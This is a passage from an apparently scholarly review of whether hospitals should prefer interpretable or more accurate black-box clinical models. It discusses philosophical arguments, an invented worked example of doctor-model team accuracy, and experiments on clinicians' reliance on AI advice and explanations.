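London also rejects the usual lesson of the pneumonia study. In his view, the model was right about deaths under the usual care, and the mistake was using it for a different purpose. With fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But this remedy works only if someone realizes beforehand that treatment records are missing, whereas the Pittsburgh team noticed the problem by reading a rule.

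### Trusting a model because of its record

A doctor who can't see inside a model still needs some reason to believe its results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory called computational reliabilism, under which people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program because the program is reliable, even if nobody can retrace the calculation.

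Four kinds of evidence can show that a program is reliable. Developers can check its answers against known solutions and experimental data, test whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model, look at how such programs have succeeded or failed before, and ask experts to judge the results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that making the program transparent would only move the problem. If a second program draws a heat map to show how a network classified a mole, a doctor has no reason to believe the heat map unless she can also see inside the second program. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, and it resembles Rudin's. It doesn't apply to a scoring system printed on a card, because the card is the model. Durán and Jongsma mainly question whether using readable models of that kind would defeat the purpose of having AI, but in doing so they assume that such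 models perform much worse.

Grote finds the theory too vague to guide a hospital. It defines a reliable model partly by comparison with an unreliable one, so if the old model was poor, a slightly better one would count as reliable. A hospital would still have to decide how accurate a model needs to be.

Doctors who are justified in believing an algorithm's prediction can still disagree about what to do. In Durán and Jongsma's example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want a doctor to weigh every recommendation. But if a doctor makes the decision, the patient's outcome depends on the doctor's judgment as well as the model's accuracy.

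### How far the comparison with drugs goes

In London's argument, a well-tested black box is like a well-tested drug. Grote objects that the results of drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. During its development, one model detected diabetic eye disease better than expert eye doctors, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor.

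This is a good reason to retest a model wherever a hospital wants to use it, but a poor reason to prefer a readable model, because a doctor who understood every step of the calculation would still have had dark photographs. Blackman and Veerapen similarly reply that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that developers can reveal the risk by being open about how they built the model.

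Another critic, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, points out that doctors know their own reasons for prescribing lithium. A doctor might decide against it if the trials had included hardly anyone of her patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare her patient with the people in a black box's training data. This comparison would catch some errors, but not the one about asthma, because the pneumonia records included people with asthma.

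Durán and Jongsma prefer a comparison with MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without being able to explain them. Blackman and Veerapen reject it, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They suggest a comparison with clinical guidelines instead, since about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. They also cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

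These examples show that doctors often act on claims without knowing *why* they are true. But a doctor who reads a guideline to admit every pneumonia patient over 65 can see that it doesn't account for asthma, even if the evidence for choosing 65 is thin. With a black-box model, she may not know what rule she is following.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, call the comparison with drugs a powerful argument against banning black boxes, but add that it leaves open whether interpretable models have advantages of their own. Someone can accept that lithium is a good treatment and still prefer one that doctors understand, if the two work about equally well.

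### From accurate predictions to healthier patients

Hatherley and colleagues' main objection is that London too quickly infers that a more accurate model will improve patients' health. A correct prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it sensibly. They point to research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque.

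If doctors ignore an accurate black box for these reasons, a less accurate model that they use could help more patients. Hatherley and colleagues say this gives designers a reason to build readable models even if the doctors' preference is a prejudice. They also suggest that preferring accurate black boxes to readable models may be a lethal prejudice, which is the accusation London makes against the opposite preference.

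A trial in Copenhagen shows that an accurate model may bring little benefit in practice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a neural network that analyzed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognized more arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster. In the randomized trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers without them.

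The network gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt thinks this may have made dispatchers hesitate. She also mentions poor training and the many false alarms as other possible causes, and notes that nobody has studied why the dispatchers acted as they did. Nobody tested a version with explanations, so while the trial is strong evidence that accuracy isn't enough, it is only weak evidence that explanations would have helped.

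The trial also found that the network and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients, although the network missed fewer. The overlap matters because, as *Disciplining Deliberation* points out, a group does best when its members have different strengths and weaknesses. A model could therefore score lower than its rival on test data and still be more useful to a doctor if it does well on the cases she finds hard.

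The same paper describes how a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. Suppose doctors have learned that a model is dependable for older patients, and an update improves its overall accuracy but makes it worse for that group. The doctors may keep trusting it for those patients when they no longer should. Developers can avoid this by keeping the new model consistent with what users have learned about the old one, but this gives up some accuracy.

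Simplicity can also reduce trust. *Disciplining Deliberation* cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them. A hospital that picks a readable model to win its doctors' trust could end up reducing it.

London could accept most of this, because he asked for trials that measure patients' health. But he disagrees with Hatherley and colleagues about what to do before anyone has run such a trial. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to give up accuracy, while they think that neither kind of model should be the default. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) likewise argues that only evidence can show whether the less accurate readable model leads to worse outcomes, because what matters most is how well the person and the model perform together.

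### An invented example of a doctor and a model

A simple formula shows what that evidence would have to measure. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice about whether each patient has a disease, and a doctor makes the final diagnosis. If the advice is wrong and the doctor overrules it, the diagnosis is right, because there are only two possible answers. Then

$$\text{team accuracy}=a\,r+(1-a)\,c$$

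where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ is the share of right advice that the doctor accepts, and $c$ is the share of wrong advice that she overrules. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | $a$ | $r$ | $c$ | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.865 |
| Simple model, if understanding helps | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.896 |
| Simple model, if understanding doesn't help | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.840 |
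| Black box, if the doctor always follows it | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 |

For every 1,000 patients, the black box gives wrong advice for 100. The doctor corrects ten of these errors but also rejects right advice for 45 other patients, so her involvement makes the results worse. The simple model gives wrong advice for 130 patients. If the doctor understands it well enough to correct 52 of these errors and rejects right advice for only 26 patients, she does better with the simple model than with the black box.

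If understanding the model doesn't change how the doctor responds to its advice, the simple model leads to 25 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and London is right. Suppose she accepts 95% of the correct advice from either model and overrules 10% of the black box's wrong advice. For the simple model to be the better choice, she would have to overrule about 30% of its wrong advice. If understanding also led her to accept 97% of its correct advice, overruling about 16% of its wrong advice would be enough. So the case for the simple model depends mainly on whether understanding helps doctors recognize wrong advice.

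The last row is a problem for defenders of readable models, because a doctor who always followed the black box would be right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the doctor who understands the simple model. Following it every time could be sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticizes the common definition of good reliance, which is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, for confusing how well someone judges the model's chance of being right with how well they choose given that judgement. If a doctor knows that the model is right 90% of the time and has no other information about the patient, she should follow it, even though she will then accept all its errors.

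She can do better than the model only if she has information the model lacks or can tell which of its predictions are doubtful. A readable model might help her, but so might training or a black box that flags its low-confidence predictions. If training or these flags led her to overrule 40% of the black box's wrong advice while accepting 95% of its right advice, the team's accuracy would be 0.895, practically the same as with the simple model.

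Helping doctors accept correct advice can also make them worse at rejecting incorrect advice. In preliminary results from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who saw a predicted outcome with each recommendation seemed to follow more of the correct recommendations but override fewer of the incorrect ones, and their overall accuracy didn't change. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) adds that the best kind of support differs from task to task. Grote and Buchholz doubt that existing experiments show people doing better with a less accurate but readable model, though they also think most of those experiments were too artificial to settle the question.

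The formula counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital that cares more about missed cancers would have to calculate the result separately for patients with and without the disease.

### Facts that the model doesn't have

Rudin argues that doctors and judges can better tell how far to adjust a readable model's predictions for facts it leaves out, which is a reason to expect them to overrule it more wisely.

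In the earlier case of the patient who has just started a new medicine, suppose the model predicts a 20% risk of bleeding and the medicine triples the odds. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, so the risk should be about 43%. But if the medicine has changed a blood result that the model uses, the 20% already includes some of the medicine's effect.

With a readable model, the doctor can look up how much the blood result added. Suppose it doubled the odds and the medicine was the only reason the result was abnormal. Without that contribution, the odds would be 1 to 8. Tripling them gives 3 to 8, so the correct risk is about 27%, not the 43% she would have reached by ignoring the overlap.

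She could get a similar answer from a black box by rerunning it with a normal blood result, but only if she knew which entry to change. Even with the readable model, she still has to judge whether the medicine caused the abnormal result.

However accurate the two models are, this argument holds only if doctors often know important facts that the model lacks. That is likely when they are choosing a treatment for someone they have examined, and less likely when they are reading a scan with no other information.

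### Mistakes in filling in the form

Rudin's argument about data entry is different because it gives a reason to doubt the accuracy figure itself. If each entry had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries, like those for COMPAS, would contain at least one mistake. Rudin writes that such errors sometimes decide who gets bail. Others have called this procedural unfairness, because a typing error alone can lead to different decisions for two people with identical histories.

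Most slips probably change nothing, but suppose that one in 20 reverses the model's yes-or-no advice. With 130 entries, about 6% of people would get the opposite of the intended advice, and a model that is normally right 90% of the time would be right about 85% of the time. A three-entry model with an accuracy of 87% depends more on each entry, so suppose that half of its slips reverse the advice. Its accuracy would fall only to about 86%, slightly higher than that of the 130-entry model.

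The argument is stronger when researchers tested the model on carefully cleaned data than when they used ordinary records, which already contain the usual mistakes. It also favors models with few inputs, which are not always the readable ones. A checklist with 130 items can be readable and still lead to errors, most of which a neural network with three inputs would avoid. The number of inputs matters less if a computer copies the values directly from laboratory machines.

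### Consent, appeals and responsibility

Some arguments for readable models are based on what doctors owe patients besides accurate diagnoses, such as reasons for a decision or a fair chance to challenge it. A hospital can provide these without harming patients' health if the readable model is just as accurate, but if it is less accurate, the hospital has to decide how many extra wrong diagnoses to accept in return.

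The argument from informed consent is probably the weakest of these. Blackman and Veerapen quote writers who believe that patients can't properly agree to a treatment unless someone can explain how the algorithm reached its conclusion. Others reply that consent has always required information about risks and benefits, not mechanisms, and that doctors may prescribe lithium on that basis. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know how often such diagnoses are wrong. A doctor can tell them that more reliably about a well-tested black box than about a readable model that nobody has tested.

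Patients may also worry that an algorithm will rank treatments by priorities they don't share. It might rank them by how much longer people live, for example, when a patient cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is the lack of choice. A readable model that offered only one treatment would have the same problem, and a black box could avoid it by listing several treatments and their risks for the doctor and patient to discuss.

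Blackman and Veerapen go further and argue that doctors never need the model's explanation to obtain consent, because a doctor with other evidence about the patient can use that to justify the treatment, and a doctor without any couldn't judge the explanation anyway. But many doctors fall between these two cases. The doctors in the pneumonia project could not have calculated each patient's risk as well as a computer, yet they knew enough to see that the asthma rule was dangerous.

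The right to appeal is a stronger argument, especially when patients compete for something scarce, like the dialysis machines in Babic and colleagues' example. A patient who loses out can't easily object to a ranking that nobody can explain. Blackman and Veerapen accept that this rules out black boxes that act on their own, but they argue that a person who makes the final decision can give reasons and reconsider.

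This reply holds only if the person actually makes the decision. A committee that approves every ranking can justify its decisions only by saying that the model produced the ranking. In the invented example, the black box gave the best results when the doctor always followed it, but that policy also gives a patient the fewest reasons to contest. A hospital may have to choose between the most accurate use of a black box and a meaningful right of appeal.

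Critics also say that it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for an error in a calculation she could not examine. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a good decision can turn out badly, so her colleagues should judge how she made the decision. In their view, she acted responsibly if she used a well-tested black box alongside everything else she knew about the patient.

That is a reasonable standard when the doctor and the model agree. When they disagree, she has to choose between her own judgement and a prediction that comes without reasons. Some authors in the review fear that doctors will follow the model to protect themselves and stop correcting its errors. With a readable model, a doctor can write in the patient's notes that she overruled the score because it doesn't count his recent falls. With a black box, she can still record the falls, but she may not be able to show that the prediction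 didn't already reflect them through some other input.

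## Experiments with clinicians and other users

Controlled experiments have tested whether understanding a model helps people spot its mistakes. Showing people how a model works, or explaining its advice, has often changed how much they rely on it but has seldom made them much better at rejecting wrong advice. Most of the experiments tested explanations of black boxes, though, so the results may not apply to models that a doctor can read.

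### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a model, record how often they agree with it, or count how many of their decisions are correct. Patients benefit only from correct decisions. More trust is harmful if the model is poor, and more agreement helps only when the model's advice is correct.

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overruling it when it is right. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong answers that people also gave. That share includes people who would have made the same mistake without the model. Researchers can avoid this by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then counting how many switch to the model's answer.

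Explanations don't reliably raise trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarizes a 2024 systematic review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, which found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones can leave it unchanged or reduce it.

Explanations that raise clinicians' trust in a model may not improve their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of imaging models. Saliency maps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of the model, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on similar examples or medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions. The review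 calls this evidence "methodologically fragile" and rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

### People who could see the model's weights

The most careful test of a readable model involved pricing apartments, not diagnosing patients. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the US public, recruited online. Participants saw eight facts about each New York apartment and estimated its price with help from a linear model.

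The researchers varied whether the model used two or all eight of the facts and whether people could see its weights. They chose the apartments and built the models so that all versions gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-variable model were much better than the others at guessing what it would predict, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-variable black box, and their own estimates were no more accurate. On average, participants in all groups would have done better by copying the model.

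People's stated trust in a model was a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people with the readable two-variable model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people with the eight-variable black box, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but both groups departed from their model's predictions by the same amount. In the second experiment, even the difference in confidence was not statistically significant.

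To test whether people could catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by an absurd $700,000. People who saw the model's weights could work this out, but in two of the experiments they corrected the prediction less than people who had the black box. The same thing happened in the fourth experiment, but only when no warning appeared.

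These are approximate differences, calculated from the test statistics in the paper. A positive number means that people who saw the weights stayed closer to the wrong price.

| Experiment | People compared | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 (0.06 to 0.31) |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 598 | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.50) |
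| 3. People gave their own estimates first | 802 | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.15) |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.57) |
| 4. With a warning about the odd layout | 403 | 0.00 (−0.20 to 0.20) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. The results of the last two experiments fit this account. When people had already studied each apartment and priced it themselves, or when a red message told them to consider its unusual layout, seeing the weights no longer did harm, but it didn't help either.

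The two-variable model ignored the number of bedrooms. People who saw its weights could see this, and the number of bedrooms was on the screen, but they still corrected the error less than people who couldn't see the weights. This is direct evidence against the argument that a readable model helps people allow for facts it leaves out.

I'd be cautious about extending this to doctors. The participants were lay people doing a short online task for a dollar or two, and probably few of them knew the Upper West Side as well as a lung specialist knows pneumonia. The task was also different, because the Pittsburgh doctors who rejected the asthma rule were inspecting the model itself before anyone used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly note that they could design the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the model's weights and could see where it would fail.

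### Biased advice for hospital clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations of a black-box model on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

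Each clinician diagnosed two cases alone and then six with the model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. They randomly assigned half of the clinicians to see image-based explanations as well. Without the model's predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
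| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model's harm was far greater than the standard model's benefit, and the explanations did not clearly reduce that harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have been a strong hint that something was wrong.

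Still, the study doesn't prove the explanations were useless. With the biased model, they improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval: −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have slightly increased the harm or undone more than half of it.

The estimates also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Without explanations, the gains and losses would about cancel out if the model were biased for 20% of patients and behaved normally for the rest. With explanations, they would cancel out at about 33%. Both figures are uncertain because they depend on small gains with wide intervals.

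Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

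This counts against the view that doctors can safely rely on a model because of its record. Ten correct suggestions are a very short record, and the radiologists had no figures from proper tests. But a doctor's impression of a real model also comes largely from the cases she sees.

Explanations did help in a study of melanoma, a skin cancer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% when they saw only a model's predictions and 82.7% when the model also gave explanations like a dermatologist's. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

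### Language models that give their reasons

Doctors increasingly get advice from large language models. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), some doctors had access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Under-reliance probably explains part of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it, though some of them may have asked it poor questions.

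Later results are better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI advice than with conventional resources, whether they saw the advice before or after forming their own opinion. Even so, doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians with language models outperformed clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, although the effects varied and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

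These trials compare having a model with not having one. To learn what written reasons add, researchers have to keep the model and vary the reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

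Step-by-step reasons appeared to work best. Radiologists who saw them were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five improved accuracy by only 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasons helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. I doubt that this explains the gain over the plain diagnosis. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the radiologists who saw those reasons received better advice. When the advice was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasons and 30.6% of the time if they saw the plain diagnosis with a faulty explanation.

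The researchers tried to separate the two effects. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the plain group. But step-by-step reasons had no significant effect when the researchers used only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That check had less data and left out the cases where the format had changed the advice.

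The list of diagnoses misled people. When the first diagnosis on the list and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied citations to medical sources as another kind of support for an answer. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answer and the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% (95% interval 67.0 to 74.5) to 82.6% (80.0 to 85.2). They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

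The doctors also judged whether each cited passage supported the model's answer. If they thought at least one did, they were much more likely to adopt the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The table shows this result alongside one from Spitzer and colleagues and one from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that added written explanations to a model's advice.

| What changed | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
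|---|---|---|
| No explanation → written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Plain diagnosis → step-by-step reasons (radiologists) | 90.1% → 90.8% | 69.4% → 69.6% |
| No supporting source → at least one (dermatology) | 34.0% → 76.9% | 92.0% → 34.8% |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable. The radiology row covers advice whose diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong. The dermatology row covers only cases where either the doctor's first answer or the model's was right, but not both, and it includes just 48 decisions with wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the supporting sources at random. Wrong answers that seem to have support may occur on harder questions, where doctors are less sure.

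Even so, no row shows a meaningful rise in the share of wrong advice that people rejected. In the invented example of a doctor choosing between two models, that share had to rise from 10% to about 30% for the simple model to make up for its lower accuracy. These experiments tested black boxes with explanations, so they don't rule out such a rise for a readable model, but they give no reason to assume one.

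Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half of them received ChatGPT-4o's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 14.0 points lower on diagnosis than the doctors who got unaltered advice (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), although they were free to ignore it. The score covers all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

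### Why an explanation may not reveal an error

Checking an explanation takes time, and people often don't do it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that explanations frequently fail to curb over-reliance because people use low-effort rules of thumb instead of analysing them. One such rule is to accept advice that comes with a reason, which can be sensible for a busy doctor. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors who rated the sources saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% otherwise. A doctor who relied on that signal would usually be right, but would accept wrong answers that looked well supported.

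Extra detail can make a model harder to check. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. If a hospital used a GAM with a dozen curves, a doctor with two minutes to read it might be overwhelmed, even if an analyst could understand it in an afternoon.

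A convincing explanation can also lead people to trust wrong advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox". Language models may be especially likely to cause it because they can write a fluent argument for almost any diagnosis. In *From Text to Trust*, however, adding a language model's analysis to predictions of income and of repeat offending didn't significantly change people's accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

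How easily an explanation misleads someone seems to depend on what they already know. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions with several kinds of explanation. The lay people deferred more to the AI, and experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. A person must know enough to recognize a bad reason before they can use an explanation as a check. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, knowing that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia should have been enough knowledge for this, but the clinicians also had to notice what the image showed and distrust the prediction because of it.

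Many studies give participants too little information for even an ideal reasoner to identify the right answer, according to a criticism cited in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025). No explanation can help much in such a study.

### Designs that worked better, and their costs

Berger and colleagues re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They asked whether learning the right answer after each case made a difference. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

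People plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations accompany mistakes, but the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Feedback is also hard to provide in medicine. A radiologist may not learn for months whether a shadow was cancer, and treating a patient can hide whether the prediction was right.

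Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice or before they can accept it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that these "cognitive forcing" designs reduce over-reliance but make a system less pleasant to use. In the apartment experiments, a mild version, in which people recorded their own answer first, removed the harm from transparency. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy significantly when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all when they saw them afterwards. Requiring doctors to commit to a diagnosis first may therefore protect them from wrong advice but lose much of the benefit of correct advice.

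The warning about unusual apartments is more appealing because it is quick to read, but it worked under ideal conditions. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual and named the problem in the message. A hospital would need a second program to detect unusual patients. That program would miss some and flag others needlessly, and doctors who see many false warnings may start to ignore them.

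Designs that seem to leave doctors more freedom can backfire. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care doctors up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose a combination of fluids and drugs to support blood pressure, and a panel of five experts had rated every possible choice in advance. The researchers expected less prescriptive advice to make doctors reason for themselves.

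| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The doctors did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.39 to 3.12). They also did better than with no advice, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.077). They did well even though the recommendations were poor. When the advice was bad, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid, and these nearby choices were far more likely to be good than choices further away.

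The doctors picked the exact recommended treatment in just 26.8% of cases, yet the recommendation seems to have improved their decisions. A study that measured only agreement would have missed this improvement and would have suggested under-reliance. Some doctors wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. None of this required an explanation of how the model worked. The doctors were specialists working on complex cases, so they had more to contribute than most people in these experiments.

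A hospital can also limit the harm from over-reliance by using a model that is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* describes a 2026 randomized trial of an AI system for lung pathology, in which the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings. They lost accuracy in 32, including 12 in which they adopted the model's error. This supports London's preference for accuracy, because the pathologists rarely had to notice that the model was wrong. The result would be less reassuring if the model were used in a hospital where it made more mistakes, because pathologists used to its being right might not look for them.

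### What the experiments leave untested

Almost all of these studies used written cases or stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Clinicians may take less care than they would with a real patient, or they may take more because they know researchers are watching. The advice was also wrong unusually often. It had errors in half the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 12 of 40 mammograms in the radiology study. Frequent errors could make people suspicious sooner than in practice, where a doctor might see dozens of correct predictions before a wrong one.

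Other studies, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, have the opposite problem of showing participants only correct advice. In such a study, an explanation that makes people agree with the advice more often will always appear to improve their accuracy, even if it would also make them accept wrong advice.

Vignettes are a particularly poor test of decisions that depend on facts outside the data. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is confused or hear that he has stopped taking his tablets, but a doctor reading a vignette knows little more than what the researchers wrote down. The apartment experiments gave people a fact that the model ignored, but no experiment described here tested how doctors use a readable clinical score when they have gathered a fact themselves that the score ignores.

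The largest gap is that none of these experiments tested the choice a hospital faces between a simple model and a more accurate black box. Such a test would randomly assign clinicians to one or the other, each with its real errors, and measure which group made better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared a readable model with a black box but gave both the same predictions, so they measured the effect of seeing the weights and not the effect of giving up accuracy. Jabbour, Spitzer and their colleagues compared advice from black boxes with and without explanations.

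Such a trial would need about 2,600 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 83%, and more if each clinician made many of them. Spitzer and colleagues had between 460 and 600 per group. Having the same clinicians use both models would reduce the number needed, although what they learned from one model could affect how they used the other.

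## What patients, the public and clinicians say they prefer

Experiments with clinicians have not tested the hospital's choice, but many researchers have asked people which kind of model they would choose. The answers have differed widely. In one study, 33 of 36 members of the public chose the most accurate system for matching donor kidneys to patients, even though it gave no explanations. In another, 70% of more than 12,000 hospital patients preferred a system they could understand to a more accurate one. Much of the difference is probably due to what researchers told people about the accuracy they would lose.

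### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small cross-section of the public that hears evidence for several days and then gives its judgement on a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate.

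The organizers chose 18 jurors for each city from 451 applicants. They matched the jurors to the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to the respondents of a national survey in their comfort with automated decisions. The jurors had no special knowledge of the subject, and each received £500 for the five days.

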